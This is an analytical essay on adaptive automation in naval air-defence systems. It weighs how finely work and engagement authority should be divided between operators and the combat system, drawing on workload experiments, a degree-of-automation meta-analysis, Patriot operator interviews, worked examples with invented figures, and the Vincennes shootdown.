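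A cognitive model estimates workload from the situation, without measuring the operator. In the Dutch model, workload depends on how much of the operator's time is occupied, how hard the thinking is, and how often the operator has to switch between tasks or between tracks within one task. The time occupied should rise with the number of tracks, while the difficulty of the thinking depends on the tracks' identities. Switching between tracks within one task is easier than switching between tasks.

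Such a model can predict demand because the combat system already has each track's speed and direction, from which it can estimate how many tracks will enter an operator's sector in the next few minutes. Performance and physiological measures change only after the operator has been affected.

But a model makes the same prediction for a tired beginner as for a rested expert, unless someone enters the difference as an input. The prediction also depends on judgements about which tracks are hard. De Greef and Arciszewski's 2007 paper places "assumed friendly" tracks among the most demanding, while their later chapter counts only unknown, suspect and hostile tracks as difficult. With the invented figures above, five assumed friendly tracks would take 30 seconds a minute under the 2007 classification and 10 under the later one, a difference large enough to determine whether the machine intervenes.

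Since each measure can mislead, the researchers combined the cognitive model with data on the operator's performance. The model indicates how much work is coming, and the performance data show whether the operator is coping. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* (De Greef, Arciszewski and Neerincx, 2010) tested a hybrid trigger with eight naval officers and reported a gain in efficiency.

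Combining measures involves a choice of its own. Suppose each of two triggers detects 80% of real overloads and gives a false alarm in 20% of the periods when the operator is fine. If they err independently, the results are:

| Rule | Overloads detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Either trigger alone | 80% | 20% |
| Act only if both agree | 64% | 4% |
| Act if at least one goes off | 96% | 36% |

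Requiring both triggers to agree reduces unnecessary takeovers but leaves more operators without help. The real gain would probably be smaller than in the table, because a flood of easy tracks could make both triggers wrong at once.

### Relief from overload, and a net for one missed track

The triggers described so far serve what de Greef and Arciszewski call global aiding, in which the machine takes over part of the work when the operator has too much to do. It should take the work the operator can most easily give up while still understanding the situation, which is why the neutral tracks went first in the example. It must return the work later, because people with too little to do lose attention.

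Local aiding is the safety net mentioned earlier, for a single track that the operator has missed or dismissed as harmless. The machine must calculate how much time is left for that track, which at sea it can usually do from range.

Suppose the crew needs 90 seconds to decide whether to engage a target, and must decide by the time it is 10 nautical miles away. An aircraft flying at 480 knots covers 12 nautical miles in 90 seconds, so its trigger must be set at 22 nautical miles. A boat doing 30 knots covers only three quarters of a nautical mile, so its trigger can be set just under 11. A single fixed range would set off the trigger too late for the aircraft or much too early for the boat.

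De Greef and Arciszewski note that an operator may also be postponing a decision that could have far-reaching consequences. This is a problem for local aiding because the machine cannot distinguish a forgotten track from one that someone is deliberately leaving alone. One of their example triggers is a hostile missile that the crew has not engaged by a certain distance, and there the machine can reasonably treat the delay as a mistake. But when an aircraft has strayed off course, the captain may be holding fire on purpose while someone tries the radio again.

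The working agreement can treat these cases differently. Under the invented agreement above, the machine could go up to VETO for the missile and fire unless somebody stopped it. For the unknown aircraft, it could go no higher than CONSENT, so it could only alert the crew more insistently. An extra button for "seen, and waiting" would also help the machine distinguish a crew that is deliberately holding back from one that is neglecting the track.

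### Asking before taking over

A machine that changes the settings can surprise the operator, who may keep watching a track the machine has taken over or stop watching one it has just handed back. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report a long-standing worry that people cannot predict a truly adaptive system, and that automation meant to reduce their work may add to it. They mention simulation studies that found no such harm, but are unsure whether those results would hold in practice. They also expect operators who are proud of their manual skills to resent a computer that decides when they need help.

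The change itself takes effort. Rowan (2023) ran three experiments with 40 participants each for a Naval Postgraduate School dissertation, *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, and found that workload stayed higher for a while after a task switched between manual and automatic control. If the machine moves work back and forth too often, this added workload could offset the relief it was meant to provide.

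Ways of changing the setting, like ways of controlling a shot, can be distinguished by what happens if the operator does nothing. In adaptable automation, the setting stays the same unless the operator changes it. The machine can also propose a change and wait for permission, announce a change and make it unless someone objects, or simply make the change. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend starting with the arrangements in which the machine proposes or announces a change, but would allow certain responses without permission when the crew's safety is at stake.

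Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, compared software that suggests taking over a task with software that takes it over without asking. In a simple desktop simulation, 24 US Army aviators had to respond to warning lights, answer radio calls, keep a moving circle on a target and manage fuel at the same time. A computer model estimated their workload. When the estimate got too high, the software picked the task whose removal should help most and either suggested the handover or made it.

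When the aviators could decide, they understood the situation much better through the change, relied on the automation more appropriately, and spent less time checking on it. Their workload depended more on the display. It was higher when the display explained what the automation was doing and why, which the researchers had not expected. The worst combination was a forced takeover with a full explanation, so adding explanations to the screen does not reliably prevent surprise.

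The software in this experiment estimated workload from the scripted scenario, including tasks up to five seconds ahead, which no ship's system can do. The aviators were therefore judging software that had advance information, and a real system would sometimes offer help when it wasn't needed. Their desktop tasks were also far less dangerous than an air attack.

If the system must ask permission before taking over tracks, an overloaded operator may still miss the request, although accepting a suggestion is much easier than choosing which tracks to hand over. Vogl and colleagues cite the argument that a forced takeover can be a vital safety net when someone is incapacitated or slow to respond.

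Global and local aiding may therefore need different rules for changing the setting. Overload usually builds up over minutes, so the system has time to ask the crew before taking over the neutral traffic, especially if it can detect more tracks approaching. With a missile that nobody has noticed, asking could use up the time left to fire, so the crew would have to give its answer beforehand, in the working agreement.

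## What does finer allocation do to workload and awareness?

Handing neutral tracks to the machine should give an operator more time for the suspicious ones. Invented figures can illustrate how much time that might save, but experiments are needed to find out whether real operators benefit and what they lose. They could lose situational awareness, which Hawley and colleagues, following the engineer Mica Endsley, describe as noticing what is around you, understanding it and foreseeing what it will do next. Workload and awareness can change separately. For example, an operator who has left everything to the machine for an hour has very little to do but may not know what is on the screen.

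### More tracks make more work

The Dutch researchers first checked an assumption behind their whole scheme, that an operator's workload depends on the number of tracks and how they behave. Eighteen university students at a simplified naval workstation had to watch, classify and identify every aircraft and vessel within 38 nautical miles of the ship, and attack any that dived towards it. Each student went through three scenarios and rated their workload from 1 to 5 every 100 seconds.

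| Scenario | Tracks | Tracks with hostile behaviour | Hostile share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underload | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| Normal | 19 | 7 | 37% |
| Overload | 34 | 16 | 47% |

De Greef and Arciszewski report that the ratings rose at each step, by much more than chance could explain. They analysed data from 17 students, after a logging fault lost the data from one other. A system that counts tracks can therefore estimate reasonably well when an operator will feel busy.

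But the number of tracks and the share of hostile ones rose together, so we can't tell which made the work hard. This matters for dividing work by track class, because if most of the load in the last scenario came from the 16 hostile tracks, a machine that took over the other 18 would help little. The experiment is good evidence about what makes the job harder, but the researchers did not vary what the machine did, so it doesn't show that a finer division would reduce the workload.

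### The 60% gain

The second experiment compared a combat system that took over work when the operator fell behind with one that did not. Four warfare officers and four assistants from the Royal Netherlands Navy took part, all with several years of operational experience. Each worked alone at four touch screens connected to a simulated ship. They had to steer and defend the ship and identify everything around it. They also had a helicopter to direct, which let them see further but gave them more to look at.

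The participants spent a day on briefings and practice before the trials. Each scenario lasted about 20 minutes. Two involved fairly traditional naval warfare. In the other two, the crew looked for smugglers among civilian traffic, and a terrorist attack was possible.

*Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model*, which appears to report the same experiment, gives an overall efficiency gain of 60% and a gain of 65% in the "asymmetrical" scenarios, presumably the ones with smugglers. If both kinds of scenario count equally, the gain in the traditional ones was 55%. The paper reports no negative side effects. According to de Greef and Arciszewski, performance clearly improved, while participants' ratings of their workload and their trust in the system didn't differ between the two modes.

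The paper's abstract doesn't define efficiency, so the 60% gain is hard to interpret. The software logged the number of tracks handled and the reaction times every second, so the measure probably uses one or both. If an operator takes 30 seconds to answer an alert without help, a 60% gain could mean answering in 12 seconds (60% less time) or in about 19 seconds (60% more alerts in the same time).

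What the efficiency gain means also depends on which tracks count, because the machine handles some tracks itself in the adaptive mode. If efficiency includes those tracks, part of the gain comes from the machine doing some of the work. The result is more interesting if only the operator's own tracks count, because then people did better on the work they kept.

A sample of eight people is enough to show a large and consistent improvement. The same people seem to have worked in both modes, and if all eight did better with help, the probability of that happening by chance would be only 1 in 256. But such a small sample is much less useful for showing that something stayed the same. Suppose the help lowered workload by an average of 0.4 points on the five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points in the individual changes. An experiment with eight people would miss that effect about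 half the time. The findings of "no difference in workload" and "no negative side effects" are therefore weak.

Some of the published statistics also make the sample look bigger than it was. When de Greef and Arciszewski compare officers with assistants in the runs without adaptive help, their test has 154 degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent observations, which is more than eight people can supply. The test seems to treat every 80-second slice of a run as an independent observation, although someone who is behind in one slice will probably still be behind in the next. The 60% may come from a sounder analysis, but the comparisons between ranks and between scenarios deserve some caution.

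Even if workload did stay the same, the adaptive help may have worked. Without it, the same officers kept their workload comfortable by neglecting tracks further from the ship. De Greef and Arciszewski connect this with Veltman and Jansen's theory that people facing more demands either try harder or lower their goals. Operators who had lowered their goals might raise them again when they got help, and so get more done while feeling just as busy. The results fit that pattern, but they would also fit a drop in workload that the rating scale was too crude to detect.

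The timing of alerts suggests that help would be most useful early in a scenario. In the runs without adaptive help, the smuggling scenarios produced more alerts than the traditional ones, mostly in the first three slices (about four minutes), when an operator is still building a first picture of the traffic. A trigger that needs several minutes of performance data before it reacts would miss most of that period.

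### Was it the fine division that helped?

The naval experiment compared working with help to working without it. In the adaptive mode, operators had more automation, it arrived when they were struggling, and it could apply to some tracks and not others. Any of these differences could have produced the gain. Neither Dutch experiment varied granularity alone, nor did the nuclear, air-traffic and uncrewed-vehicle experiments that supply most of the other evidence.

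A fair test would keep the amount of automation the same and change only how finely it is divided. In the previous section's example of an operator with twenty tracks, the twelve neutral tracks accounted for 24 of the 58 seconds of work in every minute, or 41%. In a fine arrangement, the machine could handle the neutral tracks all the time, while in a coarse one it could handle all twenty tracks for 25 minutes of each hour and leave them to the operator for the other 35. The machine does about the same amount of work either way.

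| | Coarse: all tracks, part of the time | Fine: neutral tracks, all the time |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's average load | About 57% | About 57% |
| Highest load | 97% | 57% |
| Lowest load | 0% | 57% |
| Time spent on neutral tracks | 14 minutes an hour | None, unless the machine raises an alert |

A finer division can be expected to help even without extra automation, because it spreads the work evenly. But the operator with the coarse arrangement sees all the traffic for more than half of every hour. If the machine has wrongly labelled an attacker as neutral, that operator has some chance of noticing, while the one with the fine arrangement has hardly any. An experiment would have to plant such errors to find out how much this matters, and should also interrupt the operators occasionally to ask what the machine is doing.

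### When the automation fails

The broadest evidence on how automation affects people comes from studies that vary the amount of automation rather than how finely it is divided. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) defend a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, led by Onnasch. Each experiment compared at least two "degrees of automation". A system has a higher degree if it does more of the work at a given stage, or if it also takes on later stages, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information.

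The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by amount of automation and by results, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 1 means more automation always went with a higher score, −1 means it always went with a lower one, and 0 means there was no overall pattern.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
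| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

This is the lumberjack effect described earlier, in which more automation helps until the automation fails. The workload result is the least certain. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and in two of the twelve experiments people with more automation reported a higher workload. The method uses only ranks, so it doesn't measure the size of the effects. A delay of one second and a delay of twelve count the same if both are statistically significant.

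The researchers then looked at the six experiments in which the more automated version crossed from analysing information to choosing actions. The trade-off was much steeper in these, with correlations of 0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. Only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is not strong support for automating identification heavily and engagement lightly.

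Degree of automation also cannot rank some finely divided systems against each other. If one design automates identification heavily and engagement lightly, and another does the reverse, neither has the higher degree, because the ranking has no way to weigh a higher level at an early stage against a lower level at a late one. None of the 18 experiments made such a comparison, but a crew filling in an allocation table has to make it all the time.

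The meta-analysis can still help with single cells of the table. A crew that automates engagement against missiles should expect to be slower and less well informed when that automation stops working. The experiments don't test whether approving shots against aircraft by hand would keep the crew in practice for missiles. It seems plausible, since the controls and screens are the same, but a missile leaves far less time to respond.

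### A dispute over nuclear power plants

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the effect on licensed nuclear power plant crews, who carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator with different degrees of automation. Awareness rose with more automation instead of falling, and neither workload nor performance after a failure changed as the meta-analysis would predict. They concluded that designers should be careful about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

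Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test. Their best argument is that a valve in the plant failed, while the automation that guided the crews through their procedures kept working throughout. Automation that keeps working may well help people deal with a broken valve, but we can learn little from that about what happens when the automation itself breaks down or gives bad advice.

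A ship can face both kinds of trouble. If an attack comes from an unexpected direction while the combat system is working properly, the crew is in much the same position as the nuclear operators, and more automation may help. The combat system itself can also fail by labeling a friendly jet as a missile, as Patriot's computer did when it classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile.

Wickens and colleagues also object to how the nuclear study measured awareness. Operators had to say which readings were most important in a given situation, but not what those readings currently were. An air-defence operator may likewise know that a change of height is an important clue without having noticed that track 17 is descending. The crews' ratings of whether the automation left them out of touch did fit the lumberjack effect. Only about eight crews worked in each arrangement, so the finding of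 no effect on failure performance is weak for much the same reason as the Dutch finding on workload.

These criticisms of the nuclear experiment are fair, but they don't show that the effect holds for trained crews. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open, and the later air-traffic experiment by Griffiths and colleagues doesn't settle it because its participants were students.

Jamieson and Skraaning raise a more basic doubt in a response to the researcher David Kaber. They question whether experimental data can be used to predict how people will perform in a really complex system, because such systems behave in ways that nobody foresees. They would rather study particular systems closely and draw design principles from what they find. For a navy, that would mean testing its own allocation table with its own crews, regardless of the average result from other people's experiments.

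### Several vehicles at once

One person in charge of several uncrewed vehicles has much the same problem as one person with many tracks. Two of the sixteen experiments in the meta-analysis dealt with uncrewed aircraft, and neither found better routine performance with more automation, though this might seem the ideal case for it. Cummings and Mitchell (2007) studied the supervision of several aircraft and found that the degree of automation made no clear difference. Calhoun, Draper and Ruff (2009) studied route planning, and theirs was the only experiment of the sixteen in which performance fell as automation rose.

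Both studies varied how much help people got, whereas the mixed design for uncrewed boats by van Tuijn and colleagues sets different levels of automation for different steps. They list lower workload among its advantages, because the machine filters what the boats detect and the operator can concentrate on the main decisions. They also require operators to understand "what is automated and what is not", which is much easier in a uniform design. They label the advantages as claims and measured neither the workload that filtering should save nor the effort of keeping track of the levels.

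In *Dynamic Task Allocation for Human-Robot Teams*, Giele, Mioch and colleagues (2015) built a model that estimates the human team member's workload and accounts for the coordination needed to switch to a new division of work. They consider it "overly coarse" to give each task wholly to a person or wholly to a robot. They mention many studies in which an adaptive division improved performance and awareness and lowered workload, but most involved one person and one robot, and only a few involved one person with several robots. Their list includes the Dutch naval experiment, which supports the claim about performance but found no change in reported workload.

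### The work of managing the settings

The time spent changing settings can determine whether a finer division saves any work. In the example of the twenty tracks, a neutral track takes 2 seconds of an operator's time per minute. Suppose that finding the track, changing its setting and checking the result takes 8 seconds. The new setting then has to stay in place for four minutes to recover that time. An aircraft flying at 480 knots covers 32 nautical miles in four minutes, so it may have left the area before the change saves any time.

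Changing the setting for all twelve neutral tracks at once saves 24 seconds per minute, so it recovers the same 8 seconds of effort in 20 seconds. Whether a crew gains from fine control therefore depends heavily on how it makes the changes. Adjusting one easy track by hand usually wastes effort. Automating a difficult track can save more time, because a single suspect aircraft can take up 6 seconds a minute, but these are the tracks a crew would least like to hand to the machine.

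Plays, the named instructions that set many details at once, reduce the effort just as a setting for a whole class does. But the operator has to remember what each play includes. Someone who calls a play they last used a month ago may remember that it sends three aircraft to watch the northern approach but forget that it also lets the machine relabel whatever those aircraft find.

Remembering the current settings is a burden of its own. Suppose an operator has a 99% chance of remembering any one setting correctly, and that the mistakes are independent:

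| Number of settings | Chance that the operator is wrong about at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 18 | 17% |
| 204 | 87% |

This makes the fine table look worse than it is, because on average the operator is wrong about 1% of the table in every case. With a single switch, a mistake covers everything the system does, while with 18 settings it usually covers one task on one class of track. The larger mistake is probably easier to discover, because a system in the wrong mode everywhere soon does something surprising. A narrower mistake, such as a wrong belief about how the machine engages ballistic missiles, can go unnoticed for weeks, until the first missile arrives.

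Interviews with Patriot soldiers give some idea of how these problems compare in practice. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, asked 29 operators, trainers and evaluators to rank eight problems by how much harm each could do to a mission, from 1 (least) to 8 (most). An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked as the most harmful, with an average of 6.9. Losing track of what the system is doing and will do next averaged 4.3. "Double-hatting", having to manage the system's settings and control its fire at the same time, came last with 2.8.

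The soldiers seem to worry much less about the labour of changing settings than about not understanding what the settings do, and a finer division would give them more to understand. The problem they ranked first includes not knowing how the settings affect what the operator sees on the screen. Managing the settings ranked low, but that doesn't show it is harmless, because a ranking has to put something last. Patriot also has few settings compared with a full allocation table, and its crew members can share the work, so the low ranking may not carry over to a finer division.

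Many of the soldiers already struggled to learn it all. When Drzymala and colleagues asked which one skill would help most, eight of the 31 answers concerned knowledge of the system. Another six concerned learning and memory, which the soldiers connected with how much they had to read to stay up to date. These are opinions from soldiers who work with one system, and the researchers chose the eight problems in advance. But the opinions come from people who do the job, unlike most of the data in the meta-analysis.

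### Trust, practice and quiet watches

Hawley and colleagues group the problems of supervising automation into two main kinds, loss of awareness and loss of skill. Overreliance can cause both. In the Patriot interviews, Drzymala and colleagues define overreliance as accepting the system's recommendations without critical thought. The soldiers ranked it second from the bottom, with an average of 3.0, but the warrant officers, who are the system's technical experts, were more worried about it than the others. Drzymala and colleagues suggest that people who know the system better are more aware of the danger, though they had too few soldiers in each group to be sure. If they are right, the people most likely to rely too much on the system are also the least likely to notice.

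A fine division of control may encourage operators to rely too heavily on the machine for some tasks. An operator who carefully checks tracks labeled "suspect" can feel fully in charge while accepting every "neutral" label unchecked. Those checks would never find a suspect track that the machine had mislabeled as neutral.

The easy tracks also give operators practice. Someone who identifies airliners all day learns how they normally fly and can spot one that behaves oddly. If the machine handles all the airliners, an operator sees only the odd cases and has little to compare them with. This probably matters more for beginners than for experts. The operators in the Patriot interviews averaged 2.9 years' experience with the system, compared with 13 years for the trainers, so a navy with similar crews would take practice away from people who still need it.

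De Greef and Arciszewski warn that too little work can be as disastrous as too much. Their experiment with naval personnel could not test this, because its scenarios were busy and lasted about 20 minutes, while the watches they describe last eight hours. On a quiet night there may be twenty tracks, none of them suspect. An agreement that lets the machine take neutral and friendly tracks would then let it take all of them, leaving the operator with nothing to do but wait for an alert.

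A fine division makes it possible to give some of the work back to the operator. In the example, the operator could keep three of the twelve neutral tracks, chosen at random, and identify them without seeing the machine's label. That would raise the operator's load from 57% to 67%, still below the usual limit of 70 to 80%. It would keep the operator in practice and provide an independent check on some of the machine's labels. If the choice changed every ten minutes, a person could look at all twelve tracks within 40 minutes. That would work well for fishing boats and ferries, which stay in the area for hours. An airliner at 480 knots crosses the 76-nautical-mile circle around the ship in nine and a half minutes, so most airliners would leave before anyone had looked at them.

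## When does a finer setting give people more control?

Workload alone isn't enough to decide how finely to divide the work, because an operator can have a comfortable workload on a ship that is about to attack the wrong aircraft. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a study for the Center for a New American Security, splits effective control over a machine into two abilities. Operators must be able to predict what the machine will do in the conditions they are using it in, including when it will fail, and to correct it once it does something they didn't intend.

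Finer settings mostly help the crew correct the machine, because they can change how it treats one kind of track and leave the rest alone. They also make the machine harder to predict, because the crew has more to know.

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) surveys 28 air-defence systems and lists what a person needs to control a particular decision to fire. The person has to understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to go wrong, understand the situation outside, and be able to question the machine's choice. The number of settings isn't on the list. A crew that doesn't know how the computer tells a missile from a jet fails the first condition, even if it has thirty switches.

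### The case for each

The argument for a fine division is that a crew should hand over only what people can't do themselves, because they have too little time or too much to do. A supersonic missile may leave only about 20 seconds, barely more than the 15 that a manual decision takes. A 560-knot missile leaves 64 seconds, so one person could decide about four of them in turn, but a fifth would hit the ship before that person finished deciding about it. Neither problem arises with a single aircraft 60 miles out. With one switch for everything, the crew has to hand over the decision about that aircraft too in order to respond fast enough to missiles.

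Scharre's account of risk supports this. The damage a failing system can do depends on how dangerous its task is and how long it runs before somebody corrects it. A system that waits for consent stops after each task, while one that doesn't wait could in the extreme case keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. It makes sense to accept that risk when defending against missiles, where waiting is also dangerous, and to avoid it elsewhere.

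The argument for a coarse division is more practical. An officer coming on watch has only one state to know and can learn it from a single word. Instructors can teach the whole scheme in an afternoon, and testers can try every setting. A single setting is also quick to change. If changing one cell of an allocation table takes three seconds, changing thirty takes a minute and a half, which is longer than either missile's flight. A commander can order every ship in a group into semi-automatic mode by radio, but can't read out thirty settings to each ship in the middle of an attack.

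Simple arithmetic can show how the value of a finer setting depends on the traffic, the machine's mistakes and what the person can see.

### A thousand aircraft and twenty missiles

All the numbers in this example are invented. Over several months, 1,000 friendly aircraft pass a ship. The machine wrongly labels nine of them as hostile aircraft and one as a missile. Twenty real missiles also arrive. The machine labels 19 of them correctly and one as a hostile aircraft. No real hostile aircraft appear.

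In automatic engagement, the machine fires at everything it has labelled hostile. In this example nobody vetoes a shot, so supervised automatic engagement gives the same result. In semi-automatic engagement, a person checks each proposed target, using evidence besides the machine's label, and spares 80% of the friendly ones. The person always consents to firing at a real missile, but late. If the delay leaves the ship time for one shot instead of three, and each shot has an 80% chance of stopping the missile, the chance that the missile gets through rises from 0.8% to 20%.

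| Engagement setting | Friends attacked | Missiles engaged late | Extra hits on the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic for all | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Semi-automatic for all | 2 | 20 | 3.84 |
| Automatic for missiles only | 2.8 | 1 | 0.19 |

The 2.8 friendly aircraft lost are the one labelled as a missile, which the machine attacks by itself, and 1.8 of the other nine, which a person fails to spare. Compared with semi-automatic mode for everything, the class setting loses 0.8 more friendly aircraft and avoids more than three and a half hits. Whether that makes it the better choice depends on how bad a hit is compared with a lost aircraft.

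### Where the balance tips

Let *F* be the number of friendly aircraft and *M* the number of missiles. The machine labels a share *h* of the friendly aircraft hostile, including a share *q* that it labels as missiles. When it refers a friendly aircraft to a person, the person spares the aircraft with probability *r*. The machine mislabels a share *m* of the missiles as aircraft, and a delay adds *d* to the chance that a missile hits. *A* is the harm from losing a friendly aircraft, and *B* is the harm from a missile hit.

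With automatic engagement for all, the ship attacks *Fh* friends, at a cost of *FhA*, and no missile is delayed.

With automatic engagement for missiles only, it still attacks the *Fq* friends that look like missiles. The other *F*(*h* − *q*) go to a person, who spares a share *r* of them. The missiles that look like aircraft go to the person too, and the delay costs *MmdB*. The total is

F[h − (h − q)r]A + MmdB

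Subtracting this from *FhA* gives the condition for the class setting to be better than automatic engagement for all:

F(h − q)rA > MmdB

The left side is the value of the friendly aircraft that a person saves, and the right side is the harm from the missiles that the person holds up. In the example, the left side is 1,000 × 0.009 × 0.8 × *A*, or 7.2*A*, and the right side is 20 × 0.05 × 0.192 × *B*, or 0.192*B*. The class setting is therefore better as long as a hit on the ship is less than 37.5 times as bad as the loss of an aircraft.

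It also has to beat semi-automatic engagement for all. The same method shows that it does when

M(1 − m)dB > FqrA

which in the example means 3.648*B* > 0.8*A*, so a hit has to cost more than about 0.22 lost aircraft.

That range, from 0.22 to 37.5, is wide, but the ratio can easily fall outside it. Suppose we count only lives, and assume a hit kills 37 people, the number of sailors who died on USS Stark in 1987. If the aircraft at risk is a fighter with a crew of two, a hit kills about 18 times as many people as the loss of the aircraft, and the class setting is best. If it is an airliner with 290 people aboard, a hit kills only about an eighth as many, and the crew should keep its consent over every engagement. Bertuccelli's figures for Patriot, of possibly a thousand deaths from a missed missile and ten from a mistaken shot, give a ratio of 100, which makes automatic engagement for all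 best. The same equipment with the same error rates can therefore need three different settings, depending on what it is defending and who is flying nearby.

The formula also shows when a finer setting is useless. If *F* is close to zero, as at the edge of space where Safeguard was meant to fight, there are almost no friends to save. If *r* is zero because the operator sees only the machine's label, the class setting holds up some missiles and saves nobody.

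The most troubling case is when *q* equals *h*, so that every friend the machine labels hostile is labelled as a missile. All the mistakes then fall in the one category where nobody has to consent. The Tornado over Kuwait in 2003 was mislabelled in this way. A navy can't easily find out how common such mistakes are, because it has so few wrong labels to count. If one of ten wrong labels on record was "missile", the true share could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

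The answer also depends on some of the assumptions. If people do veto a share *v* of the automatic shots at friends, without delaying any shots at missiles, *r* − *v* replaces *r* in the first condition. A finer setting then helps only to the extent that people are better at refusing consent than at using a veto. If there were also real hostile aircraft, waiting would do more harm.

The value of *r* probably isn't fixed, either. With semi-automatic engagement for all, the person in the example sees thirty proposals, twenty of which are real missiles, and may get used to agreeing. With the class setting, the person sees only ten, nine of which are friends. Someone who has learned that most proposals are wrong will look harder at each one, though the single missile among them may then wait even longer.

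### Thirty cells and three presets

An allocation table for six functions and five track classes has 30 cells. If each cell can be set to any of four modes, there are 4³⁰ possible tables, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸, while a single switch with the same modes has four possible settings. A computer checking a million tables per second would need about 36,500 years to check every table.

Testers don't have to try every table. The cells affect one another, since identification feeds engagement, so the 120 checks needed to try each cell in each mode are not enough. Testers can also check the cells in pairs. There are 435 pairs and 16 combinations of modes for each pair, or 6,960 combinations in all. A single table tests 435 of these at once, so a few dozen well-chosen tables can cover them. That would find a fault that takes two cells to produce, but it could easily miss one that needs a particular mode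 in classification, identification and engagement together.

Even one table takes a long time to test properly. If the classified number in the Navy's limits on mistakes were 100 hours, a value invented for this example, SSDS should fire missiles at a false track no more than once in 10,000 hours. To be 95% confident of that from observation alone, testers would have to watch for about 30,000 hours without a false launch, which would take more than ten years at eight hours a day.

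Live firings can't supply the missing evidence. Prengaman and colleagues call them rare events in about four years of SSDS testing, and missiles and targets cost too much for the Navy to measure the system's performance exactly this way. The operational test of SSDS Mk 1, on a ship with a full crew, had to use subsonic targets. The engineers instead run the system at a test site on land, without launching weapons, and count how often it would have fired by mistake each day. This is a sensible way to accumulate operating hours, but the results apply only to the settings in use at the time.

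Scharre goes further and argues that no amount of testing can verify a complex system under all conditions, because it can interact with its surroundings in too many ways. His argument applies to complexity from any source. Adding settings makes the problem worse, but removing them doesn't solve it, because even a single switch can control very complicated software, as Patriot's did.

Constraints and presets can bring the numbers down. A constraint permanently rules out some modes. For example, designers could fix the modes for correlation, classification, behaviour monitoring and threat assessment, and allow only two modes in each cell for identification and engagement. A preset is a complete table that somebody has filled in and tested beforehand, such as one for peacetime transit, heightened alert or a missile raid.

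| What the crew can choose | Possible tables | Possible changes from one table to another |
|---|---|---|
| One switch with four modes | 4 | 12 |
| 30 free cells | About 1.15 × 10¹⁸ | About 1.3 × 10³⁶ |
| Ten cells with two modes each | 1,024 | 1,047,552 |
| Three presets | 3 | 6 |

The last column matters because a crew may change settings while missiles are in the air, and somebody then has to decide what happens to any engagement that began under the old settings. With three presets, the crew can rehearse all six possible switches from one preset to another.

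Presets let the machine distinguish more finely between tracks without giving the operator more choices to make. A preset for a missile raid can have a different mode in each column, while the operator has only one button to press and one name to remember.

SSDS uses both methods on a small scale. In Prengaman and colleagues' example of a doctrine statement, operators can't fill in criteria that don't apply to a weapon, so nobody can authorise a number of missiles for the gun. The crew sets the track quality needed to fire by picking a word such as "Normal" or "Sensitive", which the software turns into a fixed score for that weapon. In the example, the gun is on "Sensitive" and the missiles are on "Normal". The ship's officers decide how much risk of a false shot to accept, but they can't set a threshold that nobody has approved.

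However, a preset may not fit the situation. If the raid preset lets the machine fire at missiles everywhere, and friendly jets are landing nearby, the crew needs some way to change that one cell. Each exception creates a table of settings that perhaps nobody has tested, so a reasonable compromise might let the crew change a preset only to require more human consent. This can still delay a shot at a real missile, but it can't cause a shot that the preset would have held back.

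### Knowing which mode is in force

Presets help only if the crew knows which one is active. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how airline pilots use cockpit automation, and their paper *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995) describes what happens when people lose track of the mode. A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the active one. A crash near Strasbourg in 1992, which killed 87 people, may have resulted from one. The pilots probably meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode in which their entry meant 3,300 feet per minute, a much steeper descent.

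Older machines mostly stayed in a mode until somebody changed it. Sarter and Woods point out that newer ones can change mode by themselves, for instance when the aircraft reaches a chosen height, so the pilots have to notice a change that nobody ordered. Pilots may also fail to act because they expect the automation to do something it does only in another mode. This error is hard to catch because there is no wrong button press to see.

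In an air defence system with separate settings for each class of track, the same operator action, labelling a track hostile, produces a proposal to launch if the track is an aircraft and an actual launch if it is a missile. If the machine then reclassifies the track, the mode changes even though nobody has touched a setting. Adaptive automation adds further mode changes that the operator didn't make.

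Having few modes doesn't prevent mode errors. Patriot crews had few settings in 2003, but the order to ready the launchers was still a mode error, and nothing in the order reminded anyone of the mode.

This suggests judging a display by whether it shows what will happen to a track if the operator does nothing. An operator who sees "fires in 12 seconds unless stopped" beside track 17 doesn't need to remember the table, the preset or the column. A display like that would make a fine setting almost as easy to predict as a coarse one for tracks already on the screen. It wouldn't help with tracks that haven't appeared yet, so whoever chooses the preset still has to know what is in it.

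### When a person gave the order

Scharre describes requiring a person's consent to each engagement as a natural fail-safe. If the weapon starts to go wrong, the person can change how it works or stop it before it does more damage. He acknowledges that people make mistakes and that weapons with a human in the loop can fail too. Two well-known cases involving Aegis cruisers contradict the stronger claim that having a person in the decision ensures control.

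On 3 July 1988, USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. According to the Navy's investigation, the captain authorised the shot believing that an Iranian F-14 fighter was coming at him. Members of his crew had reported that the aircraft was descending, although the ship's recorded data showed it climbing. The investigators thought stress and a fixed expectation of attack might have led people to distort the data without realising it.

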